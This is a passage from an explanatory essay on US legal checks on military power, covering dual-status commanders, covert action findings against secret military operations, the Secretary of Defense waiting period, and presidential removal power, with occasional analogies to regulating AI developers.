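It is less clear whether a dual-status commander served in Washington, though the visiting Guard members were in Title 32 status and did not need one to work together. Section 325 also provides a weaker check there, because consent comes from the commanding general of the D.C. Guard, who answers to the president, rather than from a governor. *The Dual Mission*, an opinion piece prompted by that deployment, recommended using dual-status commanders more often.

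Appointing dual-status commanders more often would help a governor who wants federal troops but also wants to keep command of the state's own. It would do little for a governor who wants the federal troops to leave, because the president can still send them under another officer if the governor refuses to share a commander. Either government can also end an appointment immediately by withdrawing its consent. An inspector who worked for both an AI developer and a regulator would be just as easy to remove if either could dismiss her.

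Congress could make the arrangement harder to leave, for instance by requiring both governments to keep the commander until the emergency ended. But a governor who feared a later dispute with the president would then have good reason to refuse a dual-status commander, even for a hurricane.

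## Military operations and covert action under separate laws

A dual-status commander must make clear which government she is acting for. American special forces abroad can face a similar question, because US law may treat the same secret raid as a military operation or a covert action. A covert action requires a written decision by the president and a report to Congress's intelligence committees, while a secret military operation may require neither.

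### What "Title 10" and "Title 50" mean

Officials often call military operations "Title 10" and intelligence work "Title 50", after the parts of the US Code that organise the armed forces and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). "Title 10" also has a stricter meaning, the legal status of a National Guard member in federal service.

The Secretary of Defense has powers under both Title 10 and Title 50, as Wall (2011) pointed out in *Demystifying the Title 10-Title 50 Debate*, so the titles do not cleanly separate the Defense Department from the CIA. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, is part of the Defense Department but does intelligence work under Title 50. When Wall wrote, the department controlled about 80% of the intelligence budget. The War Powers Resolution is also in Title 50, although it governs the use of the armed forces.

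The authority to use force usually comes from an act of Congress or from the president's constitutional powers, not from Title 10 or Title 50 (Chesney 2012, *Military-Intelligence Convergence and the Law of the Title 10/Title 50 Debate*). A CIA drone strike therefore probably needs two justifications, one as a covert action and one as a use of force.

### How presidents came to sign findings

The 1947 law that created the CIA let the agency perform "such other functions and duties" as the National Security Council directed. Presidents read this as permission for covert action, and could deny knowing about an operation if it went wrong. In September 1974 the press reported that Richard Nixon's administration had told the CIA to spend millions to keep Salvador Allende from becoming president of Chile. Within months Congress passed the Hughes-Ryan Amendment, which barred spending on CIA covert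 action unless the president found the operation important to national security and congressional committees received "timely" notice.

Almost any serious proposal could meet that standard. Chesney argues that the amendment mattered because a president who had made a finding could no longer deny knowing about the operation. The notice also gave a chance to react to Congress, which soon cut off money for a secret operation in Angola.

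The Iran-Contra affair exposed the gaps in these rules. Ronald Reagan's administration secretly sold missiles to Iran, hoping to free American hostages in Lebanon, and White House staff sent some of the profits to the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The CIA helped with a shipment in November 1985, before Reagan signed a finding. In December he signed one that tried to approve the CIA's help after the fact, and his national security adviser later destroyed it.

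On 17 January 1986 Reagan signed another finding, in which he authorised more missile transfers and told the CIA's director, William Casey, not to inform Congress. Several months later, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006), Casey promised to notify leaders of the Senate intelligence committee before any existing operation first supplied significant military equipment. Congress learned of the missile sales that November, after a Lebanese magazine revealed them.

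### The covert action statute

Congress rewrote the rules for covert action in 1991. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* defines covert action as activity to influence "political, economic, or military conditions abroad" when the government does not intend its role to be apparent or publicly acknowledged. The definition applies to every agency, not only the CIA. It excludes intelligence gathering and "traditional" diplomatic, military and law enforcement activities.

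For anything that meets the definition, the law sets out these steps:

1. **Decision.** The president determines that the action is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security.
2. **Written finding.** The president puts this in writing. In an emergency, officials may record the decision as the president makes it, but must produce a written finding within 48 hours.
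3. **Contents.** The finding names every agency with a significant part in the action and specifies whether outsiders, such as a foreign government, will help or pay. It cannot authorise a breach of the Constitution or a statute, or approve something that has already happened.
4. **Notice.** The president reports the finding to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the action begins. In extraordinary circumstances the president may tell only eight people: the top Republican and Democrat on each committee and in each chamber.
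5. **Money.** No agency may spend anything on the action until the finding exists.
6. **Changes.** The president must also report any significant change to the action.

Congress banned retroactive findings in response to Reagan's finding of December 1985. It added the rules on naming agencies and outsiders because White House staff, Israel and private arms dealers had taken part in the Iran-Contra affair.

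If a president gives no notice of a covert action beforehand, the law requires the president to explain why and provide full information "in a timely fashion". Members of Congress had argued for years over whether to set the limit at 48 hours, but they ultimately left the phrase undefined.

A finding records the president's decision and is reported to Congress, but Congress cannot veto it. These provisions of the U.S. Code expressly do not require the committees' approval before an operation starts. Members who object can question officials, appeal to the president or try to cut off funding, but secrecy rules keep them from arguing their case in public. The eight leaders receive briefings without their professional staff, which Chesney thinks makes it much harder for them to judge what they hear. Since 2010, a president who restricts a finding to the eight has had to open it to the full committees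 after 180 days or explain in writing why it should stay restricted.

### The exception for traditional military activities

A military operation usually begins with an execute order, in which the Secretary of Defense, acting for the president, directs a combatant commander to carry it out. The order can reserve some decisions for more senior officials. After the September 11 attacks, for instance, an execute order against al Qaeda required approval from the president or the Secretary for some missions in some countries. The armed services committees, which write the annual defence authorisation act, oversee such operations.

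A secret military operation can look exactly like a covert action. The 1991 statute exempts "traditional military activities" but doesn't define them, so officials rely on a definition that the White House and the Senate intelligence committee negotiated for the committee's report. Under that definition, military personnel must command and carry out the operation. Open hostilities must also be under way, or the president or secretary of defense must have approved both the operation and planning for hostilities that might follow.

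Suppose a small American team secretly disables a radar station in a country with which the United States is not at war, and the government never intends to admit it. The president must sign a finding if a CIA officer commands the team. No finding is necessary if a colonel commands it, the Secretary of Defense has approved the sabotage, and the Pentagon has an authorised plan for a war there.

The Pentagon plans for many wars that never happen, so this exception can cover a great deal. In 2009 the House intelligence committee complained that the department labelled secret work as preparation whenever it had the slightest connection to "a theoretical, distant military operation". The committee had an interest in saying so, since a narrower exception would have brought more operations under its oversight. An AI developer that had to report deployments but not tests would be similarly tempted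 to call a deployment a test.

Cyber operations made the exception harder to apply. The same code can copy data from a foreign computer and later wreck the machine, so officials may not know at the start whether they are gathering intelligence or attacking. When Chesney wrote, the military's Cyber Command and the National Security Agency also shared a base, a chief and some staff.

In 2018, Congress classified clandestine military cyber operations as traditional military activities if the president or Secretary of Defense authorises them for listed purposes, such as deterring attacks or preparing for hostilities. If an agency uses cyber tools as part of a covert action, the rules requiring a presidential finding and notice to Congress still apply (Congressional Research Service, 2019).

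### The raid on Osama bin Laden

Early on 2 May 2011, Navy SEALs flew into Pakistan by helicopter and killed Osama bin Laden, the leader of al Qaeda. They worked for Vice Admiral William McRaven's Joint Special Operations Command, the military headquarters for the most sensitive missions.

The CIA's director, Leon Panetta, nevertheless described the raid on television as a "title 50" operation. He said the president had commanded it through him, although "the real commander" was McRaven. On paper, the president's orders reached a military force through a civilian intelligence chief. This placed the raid outside the exception for traditional military activities, which requires a military commander.

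The government has never fully explained this choice. Chesney suggests that Pakistani officials might have found a CIA operation easier to tolerate than an American military one, and that the CIA, after looking for bin Laden for a decade, may have wanted some of the credit. Press reports also suggested that the military needed a host country's consent to use force there while the CIA did not. Chesney doubts that the difference is so simple, and rejects the idea that covert status frees an operation from the laws of war.

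The covert label did bring the stricter duty to notify Congress. Charlie Savage reported in *The New York Times* in 2015 that administration lawyers had concluded beforehand that President Obama could wait until after the raid to do so. The lawyers then learned that Panetta had already told several senior lawmakers about the compound. Obama announced the raid that same night, even though an operation's covert status depends on the government not intending to acknowledge its role. That status would have been more useful if the SEALs had found nobody and left undetected.

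### Convergence, or a quarrel between committees

Chesney sees the raid as part of a longer convergence of military and intelligence operations. After 2001 the CIA acquired a fleet of armed drones, some of them flown by Air Force personnel, while Joint Special Operations Command built up its own intelligence division. Mixed teams worked in Afghanistan, Iraq and Yemen. The legal rules for each operation still depended on how it was categorized, and Chesney feared that more and more secret killings would fall outside the rules on both findings and notice.

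Wall, a former senior legal adviser to special operations forces in the Middle East, thought this was largely a dispute about congressional committees. He argued that the people carrying out an operation know whose orders they are following, even if a senator can't tell a military operation from an intelligence one. The intelligence committees complained of a gap in oversight because they did not oversee military operations, but the armed services committees did, and special operations commanders regularly briefed them. Wall wanted Congress to assign oversight according to who pays for an operation and who directs it.

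Events in 2003 support Wall's argument. The Senate intelligence committee tried to require findings for secret military operations in countries where American forces had no open presence. The Pentagon defeated the proposal with the help of the armed services committees, which had their own authority to protect.

But Wall's answer depended heavily on custom. As Chesney noted, no statute at the time required the Pentagon to tell the armed services committees about each secret operation, and the War Powers Resolution might not cover one that fell short of "hostilities". Chesney proposed a duty to notify those committees, at least of lethal operations in countries away from the fighting. As Secretary of Defense, Robert Gates would not allow lethal action without first informing the president or getting his approval. Chesney also wanted Congress to write this practice into law, which a later Secretary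 could otherwise drop at will.

Congress soon adopted part of this in a 2013 statute, which requires the Secretary to give the defence committees written notice of sensitive military operations, mostly missions to kill or capture people outside the main war zones. Congress later set the deadline at 48 hours after the operation, and in 2017 it created a similar duty for certain cyber operations. These duties depend mainly on what the military does and where, so officials cannot avoid them by calling an operation preparation for a war.

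| | Covert action | Secret military operation |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The president, in a written finding | The president or Secretary if hostilities are only anticipated; otherwise whoever the execute order names |
| Who in Congress is told | Intelligence committees, or eight leaders | Defence committees |
| When | Normally before it starts | Within 48 hours afterwards, for certain lethal, capture and cyber operations |
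| Can Congress veto it? | No | No |

### The boat strikes

On 2 September 2025 the US military destroyed a boat in the Caribbean that the Trump administration said was carrying drugs. The military later extended its strikes to the eastern Pacific. By 30 September 2026 the strikes had killed 234 people, according to the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale* (2026). The ACLU, a civil liberties group, is suing to obtain the government's legal opinion on the strikes.

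The campaign needed no finding, because the military ran it and the administration publicised it, often with video. The judge in the ACLU's case, Engelmayer (2026), in *Opinion & Order*, described how it was authorised:

| Date in 2025 | Step |
|---|---|
| 25 July | President Trump authorises force against foreign criminal groups that the government has designated as terrorists |
| 5 August | Defense Secretary Hegseth issues an execute order for lethal strikes on suspected drug boats |
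| 2 September | The strikes begin |
| 5 September | The Justice Department issues its legal memorandum |

Lawyers may have checked the law first, even though the memorandum's late date suggests otherwise. Government lawyers often give advice orally and write it up later, as they did when the United States bombed Libya in 2011.

Congress has not authorised the strikes. Courthouse News reported that Trump and Hegseth defend them as lawful acts of "armed conflict" with drug gangs. In an armed conflict, soldiers may kill enemy fighters without first trying to arrest them. In *The Boat Strikes Aren’t Part of a War. They’re Murder*, Harrison (2026) denies that any such conflict exists and calls the strikes summary executions. The public cannot fully assess the government's case because the memorandum is still classified. In September 2026 Judge Engelmayer ruled that the Defense Department had used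 it as "working law", which weakened the government's grounds for withholding it. He had not yet decided whether the president's right to confidential advice protects it.

Congress has learned more than the public, though slowly. Trump reported the first strike within days, as the War Powers Resolution requires. The Senate Armed Services Committee received a classified briefing on 1 October, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drug Boat Strikes Spark Debate Over Legal Justification*. At the end of the month, its Republican chairman and senior Democrat published letters requesting the orders and a legal opinion, which they had not received. Members of Congress later saw the memorandum, and some criticised its reasoning.

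In December 2025 lawmakers threatened, in a draft of the annual defence act, to cut Hegseth's travel budget unless he handed over unedited footage of the strikes, according to the Washington Examiner's *ACLU sues DOJ for ‘immediate’ release of legal opinion*. Congress passed the act with that provision. Bert (2026) argues in *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea* that a united Congress could use the same annual act to end the strikes.

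During the first attack, the only check came from inside the military. Two men survived the initial strike. Turse (2025) reported in *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* that Admiral Frank Bradley, who was in charge, consulted the top lawyer of Joint Special Operations Command before ordering a second strike that killed both men. Notifying Congress within 48 hours could not have prevented their deaths.

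### Venezuela under both sets of rules

The Trump administration used both covert action and open military force against Venezuela. In October 2025 Trump confirmed that he had authorised the CIA to act there, and in late December news organisations attributed a strike on a Venezuelan dock to the agency. Covert action requires a presidential finding, but any finding in this case remains classified, and the public does not know what the intelligence committees learned or when.

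On 3 January 2026 American aircraft bombed targets around Caracas while Army special forces seized President Nicolás Maduro and flew him to New York to face drug charges. Just Security's *Collection* (2026) covers this raid, Operation Absolute Resolve, among other operations. The administration described it as the military helping the Justice Department make an arrest. A Justice Department opinion from 23 December, later published in part, concluded that the president could order the raid without Congress's approval because it would not amount to war in the constitutional sense.

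Secretary of State Marco Rubio said officials had called members of Congress only afterwards, because advance notice would have endangered the mission. Trump added that Congress tends to leak.

### Do officials choose the lighter duties?

Critics suspect that officials label operations as military to avoid telling Congress. Jeffrey Smith, a former CIA general counsel whom Wall quotes, thought government lawyers naturally preferred the military label for this reason. The House committee's 2009 complaint also supports this suspicion.

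The raids on bin Laden and Maduro are useful to compare because in each case special forces flew into a foreign country to get one man.

| | Bin Laden, 2011 | Maduro, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Forces | Navy SEALs | Army special forces, with aircraft from several services |
| Legal category | Covert action under the CIA's director | Military support for an arrest |
| Default rule on notice | Before the raid | After the raid |
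| What Congress learned beforehand | Several senior members knew of the compound | Nothing about the raid, by Rubio's account |

Obama's officials chose the category with the stricter reporting duty, which is strong evidence against the idea that officials always avoid it. Trump's officials had an obvious reason to choose the lighter one, since they intended to put Maduro on trial in New York and so could not have planned to hide the American role. Even under the covert action statute, either president could have delayed notice and explained why later.

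Officials clearly have room to choose which law to act under, and they weigh the duty to inform Congress alongside diplomacy, secrecy and which agency has the right people. The suspicion that they choose a law to avoid that duty is most plausible for small operations that never become public, such as placing equipment or cultivating contacts in a country where war is only a possibility. Those operations can escape both the finding requirement and the 48-hour notices, and outsiders have almost no way to count them.

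## The waiting period before a retired officer may run the Pentagon

The Secretary of Defense is in both American chains of command, the one that prepares forces and the one that directs them, so a general who wanted to arrest the legislature would gain a great deal from having an old comrade in the job. US law makes that less likely by requiring career officers to spend years out of uniform before becoming Secretary. Congress can shorten the wait for a particular nominee by passing a statute, and has done so for three Secretaries.

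### The rule and its reasons

The president must appoint the Secretary of Defense "from civilian life". Under the current U.S. Code section, *Secretary of Defense*, generals and admirals must wait ten years after leaving active duty, and other commissioned officers must wait seven. A seven-year wait also applies to several other senior civilian posts, including deputy secretary and secretary of the Army, Navy or Air Force, according to Barrett (2026), *Cao needs special waiver from Congress to become Navy secretary*.

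The waiting period dates from 1947, when Congress put the armed services under one Secretary. The House wanted to exclude anyone who had ever held a commission in the regular forces, while the Senate required only that the Secretary be a civilian. Negotiators settled on ten years and left no record of their reasons. The Congressional Research Service's *The Position of Secretary of Defense* (2021) infers three from the debates: members wanted to keep any one service from dominating the new department, to make the Secretary represent the president rather than a service, and to protect civilian control as the country began keeping a large army in peacetime. The generals of the Second World War were also more popular than almost any politician, and ten years would give their fame time to fade.

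Suppose an Army general retires in June and becomes Secretary of Defense the next January. The Army and the Navy each want $10 billion for a new missile, and there is money for only one. The officer who presents the Army's case was the Secretary's deputy a year earlier, and the Army's missile began as the Secretary's project. Even if the Secretary judges the missiles fairly, the Navy has good reason to doubt it. After a ten-year wait, most of the generals who worked with the Secretary would have retired too.

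Eliot Cohen, a historian of civil-military relations, told senators in 2017 that a recently retired general might side with the military staff against the department's civilians, or bypass the chairman of the Joint Chiefs in giving the president military advice. He also thought that "in a certain sense, generals never retire", because 30 or 40 years in uniform narrow a person's outlook.

### Ten years, seven, then ten again

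In 2007 Representative Walter Jones proposed cutting the wait to three years, to give presidents more candidates with military expertise. The House Armed Services Committee preferred five. The Senate's bill had no such provision, and the two chambers compromised on seven in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2008. Causes' *Should Congress Grant General Austin a Waiver* quotes a combat veteran in Congress who later complained that the change had passed without debate.

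Congress restored the ten-year wait for retired generals and admirals in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022*, which became law on 27 December 2021. Eleven months earlier, the same Congress had waived the waiting period for Lloyd Austin, a retired four-star general.

### Whom the rule misses

The rule covers only commissioned officers "of a regular component", so it leaves out the National Guard and the reserves. A Guard general could become Secretary within days of retiring. The rule also leaves out enlisted troops, though few presidents would consider a recently retired one for the job.

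Pete Hegseth, the current Secretary, served on and off as a Guard officer from 2003, reached the rank of major and left the District of Columbia's Guard in 2021. He needed no waiver, although he took office less than four years later. He might not have needed one even if Congress had deleted the word "regular", because the waiting period starts when an officer leaves active duty, and Hegseth's last overseas tour had ended in 2012. To cover a case like his, Congress would have to count part-time service as well.

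Whether Congress should do so is less clear. A part-time major has few protégés among the generals and no great military reputation, so most of the reasons for the rule hardly apply. Hegseth's critics worry more about partisanship. At a confirmation hearing for Navy secretary in November 2026, Senator Jack Reed, a Democrat, raised Hegseth's dismissals of naval officers and asked whether the nominee would protect military leaders "from partisan meddling in their careers", according to the Associated Press' *Trump’s pick for Navy secretary acknowledges the Iran war is straining military* (2026). A waiting period may keep a Secretary from being too close to the generals, but it doesn't address ties to the president's party.

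That hearing also showed that the waiting period doesn't cover acting secretaries. President Trump had nominated Hung Cao, a former Navy officer, to run the Navy Department. Cao needed a waiver to be appointed because he had left active duty less than seven years before, but he had already been running the department as acting secretary since April, when his predecessor left. If Congress barred an AI developer's recent executives from heading the agency that regulates it, a president could still name one of them acting head unless the ban covered that role too.

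The law also does not restrict what officers do while they wait. Austin spent part of that time on the board of the weapons maker Raytheon.

### Marshall, Mattis and Austin

| | George Marshall, 1950 | James Mattis, 2017 | Lloyd Austin, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time since active service | None | Under four years | Under five years |
| Whom the waiver covered | Marshall, by name | The next Secretary only | The next Secretary only |
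| House vote on the waiver | 220–105 | 268–151 | 326–78 |
| Senate vote on the waiver | 47–21 | 81–17 | 69–27 |
| Senate vote to confirm | 57–11 | 98–1 | 93–2 |

President Truman asked for the first waiver in September 1950, less than three months into the Korean War, to make George Marshall secretary of defense. Marshall had led the Army through the Second World War and then served as secretary of state, a job with no waiting period. He had no command in 1950, but he was back on the Army's active list at his own request. Truman therefore needed Congress to suspend both the ten-year rule and a ban on active officers holding civil office.

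Marshall's supporters argued that the war justified an exception for a uniquely qualified man. Opponents replied that civilian control mattered more than anyone's qualifications. Some also blamed Marshall for the Communist victory in China, and Senator William Jenner called him "a living lie". Marshall himself agreed with the rule. He told senators that as a young lieutenant he had wanted a soldier to be Secretary of War, but had since concluded that a soldier never should be. Congress added a statement to the waiver that "no additional appointments of military men to that office shall be approved".

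The statement was not binding, and 66 years later Trump chose Mattis, a retired Marine general. Senator David Perdue, a Republican, argued that cyberwarfare and a nuclear-armed North Korea made the moment as exceptional as 1950. Cohen supported the waiver despite his general objections, because he expected Mattis to restrain Trump. The House vote was closer than the Senate's partly because Trump's team had cancelled Mattis's appearance before the House Armed Services Committee, which angered Democrats.

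Joe Biden's choice of Austin revived the same arguments after only four years. Austin would be the first Black Secretary of Defense, and some supporters thought this outweighed the drawbacks of appointing another recently retired general, because there were few minorities in the department's senior ranks. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, called Austin "highly qualified" in the Congressional Record (2021) but opposed his waiver, as he had opposed Mattis's. Protect Democracy's *Congress* (2020), an opinion piece, urged lawmakers to refuse the waiver or at least reform how they grant one.

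Reed had warned in 2017 that such waivers could destroy the principle behind the rule, yet he voted for Austin's waiver. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, voted for Mattis's waiver, came to regret it and opposed Austin's. Once Congress had made an exception for a Republican president's nominee, it was hard to refuse one for a Democratic president's.

### What a waiver costs a president

One Congress cannot bind a later one, so the declaration of 1950 did not prevent the waivers of 2017 and 2021. But the waiting period stays in force until Congress passes an exception, and the Senate cannot lift it just by confirming a nominee. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear what the legal consequences would be if the Senate confirmed Austin without a waiver. Anyone harmed by his orders might then have asked a court to declare them invalid.

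Most nominees need only a bare majority of the Senate. A nominee who needs a waiver must also win a majority of the House and, in practice, usually 60 senators, because a minority can block a bill more easily than a nomination. That gives the opposition party a say in the choice. The Senate split 50–50 on Hegseth's nomination in January 2025, and Vice President Vance broke the tie. A recently retired regular officer with the same support would probably not have become Secretary.

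Waivers have caused presidents little delay. Congress passed Marshall's waiver within five days of Truman's request, and the Senate confirmed him two days later. In December 2016, according to the congressional analyst Davis, Congress wrote special rules into a spending law to speed the Senate's handling of a waiver. Mattis took office on Trump's inauguration day, and Austin took office two days after Biden's.

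Presidents and their nominees also have to justify the nomination. Truman assured Congress that he believed in civilian leadership as a general principle. Biden published an essay defending his choice, and Austin promised senators that he would give experienced civilians real authority. Austin's promise was not enforceable, but it gave Congress and the press a standard to judge him by.

Congress has never refused a president a waiver for a Secretary of Defense. The rule may be a formality, or presidents may ask only when they expect to succeed, and nobody can count the generals they passed over to avoid seeking a waiver.

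### How retired generals have run the department

Critics say Mattis relied too heavily on officers. Jim Golby, a scholar of civil-military relations, argued in 2019 that Mattis had made an existing imbalance worse by giving the chairman's Joint Staff policy work that civilians should have done. A bipartisan commission had warned the year before that civilian voices were "relatively muted" on central questions of defence policy, such as which region should get scarce forces. Many Americans did not know whether Mattis was retired or still serving, and Trump added to the confusion by calling him by his rank.

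This fits the fears behind the rule, but Mattis was not the only cause. Budget cuts and hiring freezes had been shrinking the department's civilian staff since 2011. The Trump administration was also slow to fill civilian posts, and the problems continued after Mattis left. Peter Feaver, another scholar in the field, called Mattis the best Secretary Trump could have had. Mattis resigned in December 2018, after Trump decided to withdraw American troops from Syria.

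Austin gave several important policy jobs to civilians, including Mara Karlin, who had criticised the Joint Staff's growing influence before she joined the department. In 2021, Biden ordered all American troops out of Afghanistan against the advice of his senior commanders, and Austin carried out the order.

The most serious lapse under Austin was that the White House did not know for three days that he was in hospital. He was admitted on 1 January 2024 with complications from cancer surgery. For part of those three days, the president did not know that the next person in the chain of command was in intensive care. Austin's deputy, Kathleen Hicks, took over some of his powers without knowing why. The lapse had no obvious connection with his military career, since a Secretary who had never served could have hidden an illness just as easily.

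Marshall's record offers evidence both for and against the waiting period. In September 1950 he told General Douglas MacArthur to feel "unhampered tactically and strategically" in advancing into North Korea. That deference looked unwise two months later, when Chinese troops drove MacArthur's forces back. But in April 1951 Marshall supported Truman's decision to dismiss MacArthur for publicly challenging the president's policy. A Secretary with less military prestige would have found that decision harder to defend.

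Three cases out of 29 Secretaries are too few to show whether the waiting period works. Presidents and Congress picked these men for their outstanding reputations, so their records are weak evidence of how an ordinary general would do. They also served under very different presidents, and Marshall stayed for only a year. Nobody knows how a civilian would have handled the same events. The evidence does suggest that a recent general can run the department without endangering civilian control, but it also gives some support to the narrower worry that a general will lean on other officers for advice.

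South Korea's constitution requires ministers to have left active service but sets no waiting period, and for decades nearly every defence minister was a retired general. Kim Yong-hyun, the minister who proposed martial law to President Yoon in December 2024, had retired as a lieutenant general in 2017. He passed orders to serving commanders in the army where he had spent his career. A ten-year rule would have kept Kim out of the job, while a seven-year rule might have delayed him by only a few months. A civilian minister might also have complied, since Yoon made the decision to declare martial law. In July 2025, Yoon's successor appointed the country's first civilian defence minister in 64 years.

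### Able candidates and the president's right to choose

Opponents say the rule excludes the people who know the department best. Many generals retire in their late fifties and would be nearly 70 before they could take office. Some also think Congress has better ways to protect civilian control than a fixed delay. Twelve presidents had been generals, as Senator John McCain pointed out in 2017, and the presidency has no waiting period. Dwight Eisenhower gave up his commission in 1952 and became commander in chief six months later.

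A president who needs a particular general can ask Congress for a waiver, as defenders of the waiting period can point out, but this favours the wrong generals. A president will find it easiest to win votes for a national hero, whose fame is what worried Congress in 1947, and is unlikely to seek a waiver for a capable but obscure one-star general.

The rule also raises the question of whether the Constitution lets Congress limit whom the president can choose. Under the Constitution, the Senate votes on the president's nominees, but the House has no part in the choice. If Congress can exclude candidates by law, it could in theory write requirements so narrow that only one person met them. In 2006, after Congress required the head of the federal disaster agency to have relevant experience, George W. Bush objected that the requirement excluded many well-qualified people and signalled that he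 might not treat it as binding.

Yet Congress has set qualifications for offices since 1789, when it required the attorney general to be "learned in the law". In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court limited Congress's power to restrict the removal of officials but accepted that it could set reasonable qualifications for appointing them, as long as they were not so narrow that Congress would in effect be choosing the official. A waiting period probably meets that standard easily, because it leaves almost every adult citizen eligible. A president might still argue that the Secretary is a special case because he or she relays the commander in chief's orders. No court has ruled on that argument, and Truman, Trump and Biden all accepted waivers from Congress instead of testing it.

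## The claim that Congress cannot limit presidential command

Presidents have accepted the waiting period for Secretaries of Defense, but have been less willing to accept limits on whom they may dismiss and what they may order the armed forces to do. Their lawyers rely on two claims that people often treat as one.

The removal claim comes from unitary executive theory, the view that the US Constitution gives the president control of all executive power and that Congress may not divide that power among others. If that is right, the president may direct and dismiss every official who carries out federal law. The command claim is that the commander in chief has some powers that no statute can limit.

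Suppose a president orders soldiers to a polling place, a crime under section 592 of Title 18, and the general in charge refuses. Under the removal claim, the president can replace the general, but the law still binds the next one. Under the command claim, if it covers this order, the law is void and no general can rely on it to refuse.

### From the vesting clause to *Trump v. Slaughter*

The Constitution describes how federal officers get their jobs but, apart from impeachment, not how they lose them. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts filled the gap with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

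1. Article II vests "the executive Power" in one president.
2. One person cannot carry out every law, so officers do it using the president's power, not their own.
3. The president answers to the voters for what these officers do, and so must be able to dismiss them at will.
4. This power to dismiss comes from the Constitution, so Congress cannot restrict it.

Roberts relied heavily on a debate in 1789, when the first Congress was creating the departments of foreign affairs, war and the treasury. Some members thought the Senate had to consent to dismissals. James Madison's side won, with wording that implied the president already had the power to dismiss.

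Congress tried to reverse that decision after the Civil War. In 1867 it barred the president from dismissing most officers without the Senate's consent. It also required President Andrew Johnson to send his military orders through General Ulysses Grant, whom he could not remove without the Senate's approval. Johnson signed the law about Grant under protest. The next year he dismissed his Secretary of War without the Senate's consent, the House impeached him, and the Senate acquitted him by one vote. Congress later repealed both laws.

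After Woodrow Wilson dismissed a postmaster without the Senate's consent, the Supreme Court ruled in *Myers v. United States* (1926) that Congress could not require that consent. It also wrote broadly about the president's control of executive officers. But in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) it ruled unanimously against Franklin Roosevelt, who had dismissed a member of the Federal Trade Commission over policy. The law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Court upheld that limit because it considered the commission's work partly legislative and partly judicial. Congress later created dozens of agencies on the same model. In *Seila Law* (2020) the Court refused to extend the exception to an agency with a single director.

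President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the same commission in March 2025 without alleging any misconduct. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 for Trump and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. The commission writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, and the majority counted all of this as executive power.

The ruling directly covers only one commission, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that, under the same reasoning, the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar agencies at will. The justices left open what happens to judges of specialised courts such as the Tax Court. They also did not address "inferior officers", who work under someone the president appoints.

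The Federal Reserve, the central bank, is an exception. On the same day, the Court ruled for Lisa Cook, one of the bank's governors, because the administration had not let her argue her case before dismissing her (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The Congressional Research Service reads that decision as upholding the governors' protection from dismissal because of the bank's distinct history.

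The removal claim is weakest in its last step, which moves from the president having a power to dismiss to Congress being unable to limit it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent pointed out that members of Congress in 1789 were arguing about whether the Senate should share in dismissals, not whether a statute could limit the grounds. She quoted a 2006 article by Saikrishna Prakash, who supports a strong removal power but concluded that the first Congress had not settled this. Roberts replied that Congress cannot limit a power the Constitution gives the president, such as the power to pardon. That assumes the Constitution gave the president an unlimited power to dismiss, which is the point in dispute. However, the Court has now adopted the argument, so Congress has to work within it.

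The ruling would probably also cover an AI regulator that wrote binding rules for developers. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, warned that the broad powers Congress gave to independent agencies now in effect belong to the president.

### What the president may order

Roberts also wrote that the president is "not all powerful" and cited *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the usual starting point for discussing whether Congress can limit presidential command.

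In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman ordered the government to take over the mills, arguing that troops needed the steel. Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents this power five years earlier. The Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Robert Jackson agreed in a separate opinion, which sorts presidential acts by what Congress has done about them:

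- **Congress has authorised the act.** The president can use his own powers and any that Congress is able to give him. Eisenhower was in this position when he sent paratroopers to Little Rock under the Insurrection Act.
- **Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it.** Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the answer may depend on events. In 1951 Truman sent four divisions to Europe without a statute either way.
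- **Congress has forbidden it.** The president's power is at its "lowest ebb", and he wins only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control. In 2014 Barack Obama exchanged five Taliban prisoners for an American sergeant without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that a statute required. Government auditors concluded that he had broken the law.

Jackson's scheme does not settle which military matters are beyond Congress's control. He accepted that Congress could not take command away from the president, but added that "only Congress can provide him an army or navy to command".

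Two other cases concern military operations more directly. During an undeclared naval war with France, Congress let the navy seize American ships sailing to French ports. John Adams's administration ordered captains to seize ships sailing from those ports as well. Captain George Little captured the *Flying Fish* as it sailed from a French port, but the ship turned out to be Danish. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804) the Supreme Court made Little pay damages, because a presidential order could not authorise a seizure outside the limits Congress had set. Congress later reimbursed him.

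*Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006) concerned Osama bin Laden's former driver, whom George W. Bush wanted to try before a military commission at Guantánamo Bay. The commission could exclude defendants from parts of their trials. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that the commission's rules broke the statute on military justice, and that a president may not disregard limits Congress has validly placed on his powers. Congress authorised new commissions within months.

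Defenders of the command claim can answer that both cases concerned matters the Constitution expressly lets Congress regulate, captures and military justice, and that neither involved a law telling a general how to fight. In *Hamdan* the government did not even argue that Bush could ignore a valid statute. The best judicial support for the claim is Chief Justice Salmon Chase's separate opinion in *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), where he wrote that Congress may not interfere with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns". But the Supreme Court has never struck down a law on that ground.

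### How much command is beyond Congress's reach

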